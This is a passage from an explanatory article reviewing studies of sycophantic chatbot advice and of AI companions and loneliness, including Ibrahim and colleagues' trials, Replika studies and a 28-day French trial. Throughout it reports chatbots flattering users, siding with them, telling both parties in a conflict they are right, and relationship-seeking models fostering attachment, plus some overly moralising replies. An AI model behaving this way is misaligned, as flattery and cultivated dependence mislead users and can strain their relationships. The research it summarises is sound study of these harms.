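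They also lacked a comparison group that received no advice, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Their own experiment included one. In it, 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how much money to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to their decision.

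The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. It still brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chat. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to push them apart. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, 77% of its arguments supported the participant, and decisions ended up about as far apart as they were without a chat.

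This weakens the assumption that sycophantic advice must be worse than none. But none of the 30 decisions involved someone the participant knew. A chatbot can give an investor useful facts even while flattering them. In a family quarrel, the most useful missing information may be the other person's side of the story, which the chatbot doesn't have.

### What people want from friends and get from AI

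Approval could also affect relationships that are going well. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in five studies with 3,075 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Cheng and Lee also worked on these studies, which compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one. Because GPT-4o tends to affirm users even when not instructed to, the researchers added a second step to remove any approving language from the neutral version's replies.

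In the first study, 228 participants each described a personal problem and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. Participants cared much more about getting emotional support (understanding and care) from a person than from an AI (d = 0.77), and also much more about getting esteem support (recognition of their strengths and reassurance that their feelings make sense) from a person (d = 0.64). They cared somewhat more about getting certainty about what to do from a person (d = 0.29). There was no clear difference for information and practical advice.

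In the second study, 391 people discussed their problem with one of the two AIs. They rated the sycophantic AI higher than the neutral one on emotional support (d = 0.54), esteem support (d = 0.73) and certainty (d = 0.39), but not on information. People had said they wanted the first three from those close to them, but were equally happy to get information from an AI.

The third study tested whether this changed what people expected from someone close to them. Before the chat, 592 participants named a friend, relative or partner they would normally ask about the problem. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to get this person to understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

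These results fit the idea that AI changes people's expectations. For example, a man might tell an AI about a bad day at work and get an understanding reply at once. His brother would first need to ask who the new manager is, and might then say that the manager has a point. Calling his brother may then seem like hard work, or unnecessary. But the study measured only participants' expectations, since none of them went on to have the conversation with a person. The brother might have been more understanding than the man expected.

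### Three weeks of agreeable advice

In the fourth study, the researchers assigned 1,364 people, chosen to resemble the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from 16 topics. Most topics involved a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because uncritical approval could do real damage, so the study probably shows larger differences between the AIs than a random set of conversations would.

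People who used the sycophantic AI became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between these inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a 7-point scale (d = 0.19). Feeling understood by the AI explained more of this shift than finding its advice helpful did, and feeling more certain did not explain it.

The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small (d = 0.20), so the two groups' scores largely overlapped, and both groups were fairly satisfied on average.

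The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main test. They also compared the sycophantic AI with the neutral AI, not with the group that used no AI, whose members filled in only the first and last surveys. Which AI people used affected how satisfied they were with their social lives, but this comparison can't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered their satisfaction or the neutral AI raised it.

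### Why satisfaction was lower

Ibrahim and colleagues examined whether how well participants felt understood could help explain the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction between the groups. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, this gap was only 0.13 points. Mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one difference between groups is explained by another, attributed 0.079 points (41%) of the difference in satisfaction to the narrower gap. The remaining difference of about 0.11 points was not distinguishable from chance.

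The lower satisfaction depended on how close the AI came to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain it on its own. The sycophantic group did not feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did (d = −0.08). The researchers conclude that the AI raised the standard by which participants judged the people around them.

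This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the difference in satisfaction. The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI, but they couldn't control the size of each person's gap. If a participant's friends let her down one week, she would probably feel less understood by people, which narrows the gap, and less satisfied with her social life, even if the AI caused neither. The explanation also leaves 59% of the difference unaccounted for, and that remainder could be a real effect even if it is too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

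### What did not change

Over three weeks, the sycophantic group spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did (d = −0.03), but enjoyed it slightly less. There was no sign that agreeable advice displaced human contact more than neutral advice did.

The two groups felt equally understood by other people, and three of the study's four main outcomes also showed no clear difference between them. They were equally willing to admit that they might be wrong (d = 0.01). Compared with the other group, the sycophantic group did not rate themselves significantly more favourably relative to the average person (d = 0.06). They rated themselves slightly more favourably relative to specific people in their lives (d = 0.11), but this could easily be chance. The only main outcome that clearly changed was the inclination to ask the AI for advice.

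Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence that the effects were larger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. For the three-week study, however, they report this only for the main outcomes, which did not include satisfaction. It also takes a much larger sample to show that an effect differs between two kinds of people than to show that it exists, so a study that finds an average effect of 0.2 could easily miss such a difference. The result is a reason to doubt that only isolated people are affected, but they may still face extra risk because they have fewer friends to offer a second opinion.

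### Did people blame others more?

The sycophantic group may also have been less satisfied because an AI that keeps telling people their quarrels are not their fault could make them think worse of the people they quarrel with. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an additional study with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral AI, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

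This can be consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that approval made people feel more in the right, because the studies measured different things. A woman who forgot her friend's birthday might decide, after talking to a sycophantic AI, that she had been too busy to remember and has nothing to apologise for. She would feel more in the right and be less inclined to make amends, but she wouldn't blame her friend.

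The comparison groups probably matter more. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving AI with a disapproving one, and an AI that tells people they behaved badly could make them more willing to apologise. The additional study used a neutral AI instead of a disapproving one and found little or no effect, as we would expect if most of Cheng and colleagues' effect came from the disapproval. But if people hear neutral replies as mild approval, as Cheng and colleagues found, both groups in the additional study received some approval, and the comparison would understate approval's effect.

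Cheng and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that the stance an AI takes can influence how people handle a conflict. They are much weaker evidence that people who consult an agreeable AI end up less willing to apologise than if they had consulted nobody, and current evidence cannot settle that question. A better test would assign people with a real conflict to an approving AI, a neutral one, a disapproving one or no conversation, then measure blame and willingness to apologise. It would also ask the other person a month later whether they had received an apology.

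### Which kind of AI do people choose?

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation about a personal problem with each of three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. They then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging AI more often said that its advice was the most objective.

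Conlon and Schwardmann found almost the opposite preference, with participants rating the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may want a chatbot to take their side after a partner leaves them, but have little use for that when working out a tax bill. The ordinary chatbot was also already sycophantic, so people may like some approval without always wanting more.

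If people prefer the sycophantic AI even after trying the others, offering a choice of conversation styles probably won't protect them on its own. Warnings may not help much either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* that labels reduced people's trust in a sycophantic AI but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair a conflict.

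### Do the results apply to current chatbots?

In both groups' live conversations, participants talked to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o that followed the researchers' instructions. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did at the time. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral version is less like a real product because it needed an extra step to remove the approval that ordinary models add. Switching from one commercial chatbot to another would probably be a smaller change than switching between the two versions in the study.

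Newer models are still sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including the leading ones as of September 2026. Every model's replies contained more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and sycophancy had shown no clear trend since 2024. All of the models were less sycophantic than the version the researchers had deliberately made more sycophantic.

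Some companies have made progress on relationship advice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had given in to the user. Training against sycophancy can also go too far. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are overly discouraging or moralising. A chatbot that scolds someone after a quarrel might prompt more apologies, including some that the person does not owe.

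Tests of models can also produce different replies from those the public sees. Researchers usually reach a model through an API, a connection for software developers, while most people use an app or website, where the company adds its own instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared website and API replies from four chatbots. They looked for replies that validated the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's framing, or took the user's side, whichever side that was. On average across these measures, ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic in 82% of cases on its website and 64% through the API. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also more sycophantic on their websites, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less so.

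Some of those replies may simply have been polite, but telling both people in a conflict that they are right is harder to excuse. Klem and Peters described each of 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each person's point of view. Through the API, DeepSeek told both people they were in the right in 82% of conflicts, compared with 43% on its website. ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher on its website than through the API. If a husband and wife each ask such a chatbot about the same argument, it may tell both of them that they are right.

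Longer use may make the problem worse. The AI in Ibrahim and colleagues' study kept no memory between conversations, yet participants felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks. Many products now remember their users. Jain, Park, Viana and colleagues (2025) found that giving a model a profile of the user, built from past conversations, usually made it agree with the user more, with an increase of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University, said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to increase the longer people talk to a model. No experiment has yet tested how an AI that remembers a user's past quarrels affects a marriage or friendship over a year.

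## Do conversations with AI companions reduce loneliness?

A conversation with an AI companion usually makes people feel less lonely for a while. Trials lasting two to four weeks have not shown that this relief leads to a lasting improvement. In the largest trial, people who were asked to talk to an AI every day ended up lonelier than people who carried on as usual.

Many people turn to companions because they are lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that 19.5% of Replika's app reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Most of these Replika reviews were positive, but reviews can't show whether the app helped. Lonely people may just like such apps more, as one Cleverbot reviewer suggested: "It's only fun for lonely people but it's fun".

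### Relief after a short conversation

In April 2023, the researchers randomly assigned online participants to spend 15 minutes with an AI companion, with another participant, on YouTube or alone with their thoughts. Before and after, everyone answered three questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship.

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale among people who talked to an AI companion, 7.1 points among those who talked to a person, and 3.1 points among those who watched YouTube. It rose by 4.9 points among those who sat alone without a phone or pet.

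The companion's benefit depends on what it is compared with. The companion was 11.7 points better than sitting alone, 3.7 points better than YouTube, and about the same as talking to a stranger. Sitting alone for 15 minutes without a phone made people lonelier, so almost any activity would seem helpful by comparison.

The companion's advantage over YouTube is less certain than the paper suggests. The fall in loneliness was statistically significant in the companion group and narrowly missed significance in the YouTube group, but that doesn't show that the two groups differed. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests chance could explain the gap. The groups were small, with 54 people using the companion and 37 watching YouTube, partly because the researchers excluded about half of the original participants for failing a comprehension question that the researchers think was confusing.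 The results were similar when those participants were included.

A later experiment with 1,381 people gives stronger evidence that a chatbot's manner matters. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after 15 minutes with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant (d = 0.38 for the difference). It barely changed with a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. Feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than ratings of its competence did.

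However, the researchers had told the assistant not to respond emotionally, and they labelled each of its messages as AI-generated. ChatGPT is usually much warmer than that, so the experiment doesn't show that a companion app relieves loneliness better than an ordinary chatbot.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial. One group talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each conversation. A comparison group only rated their loneliness, once a day. Loneliness fell after the conversations on all seven days, by an average of 5.9 points (d = 0.20). On four of those days, it was significantly lower after a conversation than in the comparison group.

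This shows that the relief can return each day, but not that it lasts from one day to the next, because the groups were compared using ratings taken straight after a conversation. Someone who feels better then may be just as lonely as before by bedtime.

Loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, whose only task was a survey that took less than two minutes. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins supportive. If a questionnaire can have this effect, a drop in loneliness after using a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, unless the study has a comparison group.

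### Trials lasting two to four weeks

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested a companion on first-semester students, many of whom have left old friends behind and haven't yet made new ones. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they assigned 296 students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group messaged Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, another texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and about 2% in each of the other groups.

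Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but talking to Sam didn't make them less lonely after two weeks.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathetic replies can't explain the result. Students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards a person, and Li suggests that people need to give care as well as receive it. A simpler explanation is that the human partner was a possible new friend, which may have mattered more than anything in the messages. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. All of the pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting, and a third exchanged contact details at the end.

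Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared Replika with word games such as Wordle. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day on one or the other for 21 days and sent screenshots as proof. Of the 183 people who started, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure that covers friendships, family relationships and belonging.

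The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a 5-point scale after the first week), but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. But they asked participants only whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". Participants could have been thinking of Replika, or feeling a need that Replika had failed to meet.

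In the largest trial, however, people asked to have personal conversations with an AI became lonelier than a comparison group. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their sample of French adults to have at least one such conversation a day for 28 days, using an AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual. The AI group also became less satisfied with life than the comparison group, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the sample at 12,365 people and reports that the AI group spent less time in person with friends and family, although they rated their AI conversations as pleasant.

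Two other month-long trials gave everyone a chatbot and varied how they used it or how it behaved. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They varied the topic (personal, non-personal or open) and the format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice). The paper's revised abstract reports no significant effect of these differences on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

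*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers identified a pattern in these numbers associated with relationship-seeking replies, then added or subtracted it in varying amounts as the model ran. The replies were cold and formal when they subtracted the most, and when they added the most, the model joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

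Researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions of an AI, some relationship-seeking and others colder, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For comparison, they ran a separate study in which 1,506 people had only one conversation. The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on social health, a score that combined loneliness with contact with friends and family. The estimated benefit over the colder versions was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10.

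The table compares the trials that lasted a week or more.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Compared with | Measure of loneliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 online adults who finished | Companion, 15 minutes a day for 7 days | Rating loneliness once a day | 3 UCLA questions, just after each chat | Lower after chatting, significantly so on 4 days |
| Li and colleagues | 296 first-semester students | Supportive chatbot, daily for 2 weeks | Texting a fellow student, or a one-sentence journal | UCLA scale, before and on day 15 | No better than the journal; only texting a student helped |
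| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 online adults | Replika, 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Word games | 20 UCLA questions, four times | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | A personal AI conversation, daily for 28 days | Carrying on as usual | 3 UCLA questions and a 0–10 rating | Lonelier |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | ChatGPT, 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Other topics and voices; everyone had a chatbot | Loneliness questionnaire | No significant difference |
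| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | AI, 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | Warmer or colder versions; everyone had an AI | 8 UCLA questions, combined with a measure of social ties | No discernible difference |

### No better than a diary, or harmful?

A chatbot that works no better than a diary isn't necessarily harmful. Loneliness fell slightly in both the chatbot and journal groups at UBC, and the researchers say their study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. Someone who enjoys talking to Sam loses little if they would otherwise have written one sentence in a notebook, but more if they would have texted a classmate.

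The smaller trials could also have missed a modest effect in either direction. With about 78 people finishing in each group, Guingrich and Graziano had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget and colleagues expected to be able to detect a difference as small as 0.06. If daily AI conversations raise loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, a trial the size of Guingrich and Graziano's would usually miss the increase, so its result is compatible with the French one.

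The same sensitivity means the French result could be statistically clear but too small for most participants to notice, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of how much the effect matters.

The French trial is the best evidence so far that daily personal conversations with an AI can be harmful on average. It randomly assigned people either to have these conversations or to go on with their ordinary lives. The researchers had also set out opposing predictions in advance. The conversations might help people cope and encourage them to see others, or they might encourage brooding and replace human company. The results favoured the predictions of harm.

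It is less clear that the AI itself was responsible. Participants had to discuss their experiences, feelings, goals or concerns every day, while the comparison group had no similar task. A woman who goes over a quarrel with her mother every evening might feel worse whether she describes it to a chatbot or writes about it in a notebook. Fréget told Fortune that an AI conversation might "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. A third group that wrote privately about the same subjects would have helped separate the effect of the AI from the effect of dwelling on problems.

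Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that the subject of conversation does matter. People who discussed emotional topics with the AI for a month had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed British politics. But the emotional-topics group did about as well as people who had only one conversation, while the politics group did better. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have gained by using the AI another way, rather than harming them directly. The comparison with people who had one conversation is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

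The extra dinners eaten alone are particularly relevant to displacement. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic AI spent about as much time with others as people who used a neutral one. Comparing two AIs can't detect contact that both displace equally, but the French trial could, because its comparison group carried on as usual. *Pre-Analysis Plan* listed meals alone as an outcome before the trial began, so the researchers did not pick it out afterwards. The finding still relies on people's own reports, and participants knew which group they were in. In a trial that took AI away instead, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) also found that loneliness was lower, by 0.099 standard deviations after two weeks.

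### Assigned use and chosen use

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the randomly assigned topics and voices made no significant difference to loneliness. However, people who chose to use ChatGPT more, beyond the required five minutes, were lonelier, saw less of other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. The trial is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, but the link to loneliness comes from how much people chose to use ChatGPT, which wasn't randomly assigned.

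The researchers did not assign people to use ChatGPT more, so this comparison has the same weakness as an ordinary survey. The associations were also small, with coefficients of no more than 0.06 in absolute value, according to Guingrich and Graziano. Outside the laboratory, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found that, over 12 months, greater use predicted more emotional isolation but not a broader lack of social connection.

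Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks of the MIT and OpenAI trial, but every participant had a chatbot, so we can't tell whether it would have fallen anyway. Loneliness can fall without a chatbot, as it did in De Freitas and colleagues' comparison group.

Random assignment has a different drawback. Most people who use a companion have chosen to, but a trial also assigns one to people who would not. People who don't want to discuss their feelings with software may find 28 days of it tiresome, while others look forward to it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used the same nine combinations of topic and voice as the MIT and OpenAI trial, and asked people at the start whether they would choose an AI or a person to talk to about personal issues. AI support was better only for those who chose it, but preferences shifted even among those who had not.

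If that is right, trials that assign a chatbot to everyone may understate its benefits for willing users. Researchers could instead recruit people who already want a companion and make a randomly chosen half wait a month for it. This would be better than going back to comparing heavy users with light ones, because chance would decide who got the companion first.

### Would lonelier people benefit more?

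Most of these trials recruited ordinary adults or students. Petrova notes that the average student in the UBC trial rarely felt very isolated, so there was limited room for improvement. The students also had classmates around them. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, said companions might be more valuable for people who are more isolated, such as elderly adults.

There isn't much evidence either way. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, such a fall could come from the attention participants receive or from the passage of time. Guingrich and Graziano found that more vulnerable people, judged by loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures, did not report a greater effect on their relationships. But only 31 of the Replika users were vulnerable by these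 measures, so the trial could easily have missed a difference.

The right comparison also depends on the person. A student in a hall of residence could realistically text a classmate instead, while a housebound widow whose friends have died may otherwise be watching television. An AI companion could be worse than a classmate but still better for her than television. None of these trials tested whether a weekly visitor would help someone like her more.

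### Seeing the chatbot as a person

Average results can hide differences in how people think about a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano measured anthropomorphism by asking participants how much they attributed human qualities to Replika, such as consciousness, feelings and the ability to make plans. People who wanted company more at the start anthropomorphised Replika more (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not. Those who anthropomorphised it more also said that it had a larger effect on their social lives (0.52).

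The researchers then used mediation analysis, as Ibrahim and colleagues did to study satisfaction, and estimated that anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting a social effect. On this account, a person who wants company starts to treat Replika as someone with a mind, and then carries habits from those conversations into conversations with people.

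The main analysis measured how large an effect people reported, whether good or bad. In the analysis of direction, people who anthropomorphised Replika more tended to say it had helped their relationships. That doesn't support the fear that seeing a chatbot as human damages other relationships, though people who are fond of a companion may be poor judges of how it has affected them.

Two other results also give reason for doubt. People who attributed human qualities to the word games reported larger social effects from them, and the link was about as strong as it was for Replika in the mediation analysis (0.31 and 0.30), so some participants may simply give higher answers to both kinds of question. Anthropomorphism was also unrelated to scores on the separate social health questionnaire, which did not ask people to judge Replika's influence.

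Kirk and colleagues' trial is a stronger test because it randomly varied how human the AI seemed. People given a relationship-seeking AI rated it 14 points higher as a friend on a 100-point scale and were 11 points more likely to feel that AI seemed conscious. Their social health did not measurably change. So making an AI seem more human can change how people think about it over a month without making them more or less lonely.

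### Attachment without lasting relief

Relationship-seeking AI did make people more attached. In the first session, participants found it 11 points more engaging than the colder versions. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. Participants were also sadder each week when conversations with the relationship-seeking AI ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They were more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future.

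Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, a pattern known from addiction research. About 23% of participants showed it. The researchers estimate that one more person would develop it for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking AI instead of political ones with a colder AI. These are early signs at most, because the categories come from trends in a few ratings over four weeks, not from a diagnosis. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI.

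At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Their sense of being understood, which might have justified the attachment, declined over the month in every group, and faster with relationship-seeking AI. This conflicts with Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, in which people felt increasingly understood. The two studies used different models and topics, and neither shows which result is more typical of commercial products.

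Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking setting of 0.5, on a scale where 0 was the model's normal behaviour and 1 the maximum. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3. Companies often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, where relationship-seeking replies are most attractive, so they could end up near the setting that creates the most attachment without aiming for it.

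Most people assigned a companion do not seem to become hooked. Among people who answered a survey four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. In a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano describe, people who used chatbots for emotional conversations became more attached to them but not more dependent. Still, six of the 65 Replika users surveyed said they were using it indefinitely. A trial of this size can't show whether a companion is good for those six people, or whether they still see their friends.

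## What happens to users over months, and who fares worst?

Studies longer than the month-long trials usually follow people who chose to use chatbots. They have found that lonely people turn to chatbots more, and some have found that users then become lonelier. Because loneliness can lead people to use chatbots, it is hard to tell from these studies whether chatbot use also makes people lonelier.

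### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, people reported how emotionally isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, having regular conversations and seeking companionship. At each survey, 26% to 30% of people had used a chatbot socially.

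Repeated surveys can show which change came first. If a woman feels more isolated in January and is using a chatbot more by May, that fits the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots. The reverse order, with more chatbot use in January and more isolation by May, fits the idea that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn found both patterns, so someone could turn to a chatbot because she is lonely and then become lonelier.

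When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still tended to use chatbots more four months later, but using chatbots more did not significantly reduce their sense of connection. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* attributes the difference from the isolation results to social connection being more stable than feelings of isolation. Someone can feel isolated during a bad few months while she still has the same friends, so a question about recent isolation could pick up a change that a broader measure would miss.

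Chance could also explain the difference. The isolation measure was a single question, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about them. Their evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots held up on both measures, so it is stronger than their evidence that chatbots make people lonelier.

A third cause could still explain why isolation follows chatbot use, if it affects chatbot use first. A man whose marriage is slowly failing might ask a chatbot for advice in spring and feel isolated by autumn, and the survey would count his request for advice as social use. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent, and people who had been through one did not go on to use chatbots more. But a marriage can be in trouble long before any event the survey would count.

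### Replika users before and after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, led by a team at Aalto University in Finland, studied Reddit posts rather than asking people how they felt. They identified 3,451 users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on the largest Replika forum, then collected each person's Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first post in any Replika forum. Software trained on forums such as r/lonely and r/depression estimated the share of posts showing signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

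These people might have become lonelier even without Replika, so the researchers compared them with three groups of people, who posted in forums about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, or forums about films and cute animals.

Next, the researchers made the groups more alike. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on how often they had posted in the earlier year, which words they had used and how much distress their posts had shown. They then sorted everyone into narrow bands by this probability and compared people only within the same band. In effect, they compared a Replika user who had often written about being alone with other people who had done the same. Dropping the bands with too few people left 1,984 Replika users.

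Finally, the researchers compared how much each group had changed. If lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.5% among similar people, the difference would be (3 − 2) − (2.5 − 2) = 0.5 percentage points. The table gives the actual differences.

| Posts showing signs of | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice-assistant forums | Compared with film and animal forums |
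|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 points | +0.58 points | +0.44 points |
| Depression | +1.28 points | +1.83 points | +1.67 points |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 points | +0.95 points | +0.61 points |

All nine differences are statistically significant. Replika users also came to write more about other people and relationships.

However, lonely language hardly rose among Replika users (+0.03 on the researchers' measure of change), while it fell in all three comparison groups (by between 0.30 and 0.47), so most of the gap came from other people becoming less lonely. The matching could have caused some of this. To match a lonely Replika user with someone from a film forum, the researchers needed a person whose posts had been unusually lonely that year. Some of those people were probably having a bad year and would have recovered in the next one. If Replika users' loneliness was more persistent,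 the method would show a gap even if the app had no effect. This is less of a problem for the result on suicidal thoughts, because signs of these rose among Replika users (+0.12) as well as falling in the other groups.

Matching also can't account for events that people had not written about. Many of the companion users the researchers interviewed had turned to AI during grief, loneliness or a relationship breakdown. One man had lost his partner and gave his companion the persona of a celebrity who reminded him of her. If people join a Replika forum shortly after a death or a breakup, they will be sadder in the year after joining than in the year before, whatever effect the app has.

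The study's dating and selection of posts cause further problems. Someone may have used Replika for months before first posting about it, in which case some of the "before" year belongs in the "after" year. The researchers also don't report excluding posts from the Replika forums, where people often explain that they downloaded the app because they were lonely. The software would count such a post as a sign of loneliness after Replika. In February 2023, early in the period studied, Replika removed erotic role-play, which upset many users. Their distress is a real harm, but a different one from the slow loss of friends.

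Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the study as one of the first causal studies of its kind, but Yuan and colleagues write in the paper that it cannot establish true causality. The study is good evidence that people who take up Replika and write about it are a troubled group who do not recover as well as people who seemed similar, but it does not show whether Replika is the reason.

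The 18 interviews suggest how a companion could have either effect. A widower whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out rehearsed what he wanted to say with a fictional character who resembled her, and said it helped him organize his thoughts. A woman in her late teens or early twenties said she no longer saw the need for friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put people first, but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks a companion's constant support makes human relationships seem to take more effort by comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a similar change in expectations after conversations with a sycophantic AI.

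At least one long study found that people who used Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious than a comparison group after one, three and five months, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. The two groups had been similarly lonely at the start. The comparison group had access to counselling and health education, so Replika was not being compared with no support at all. But participants knew whether they were using Replika, and people who expect an app to help may rate themselves more favourably.

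### What people tell their companions

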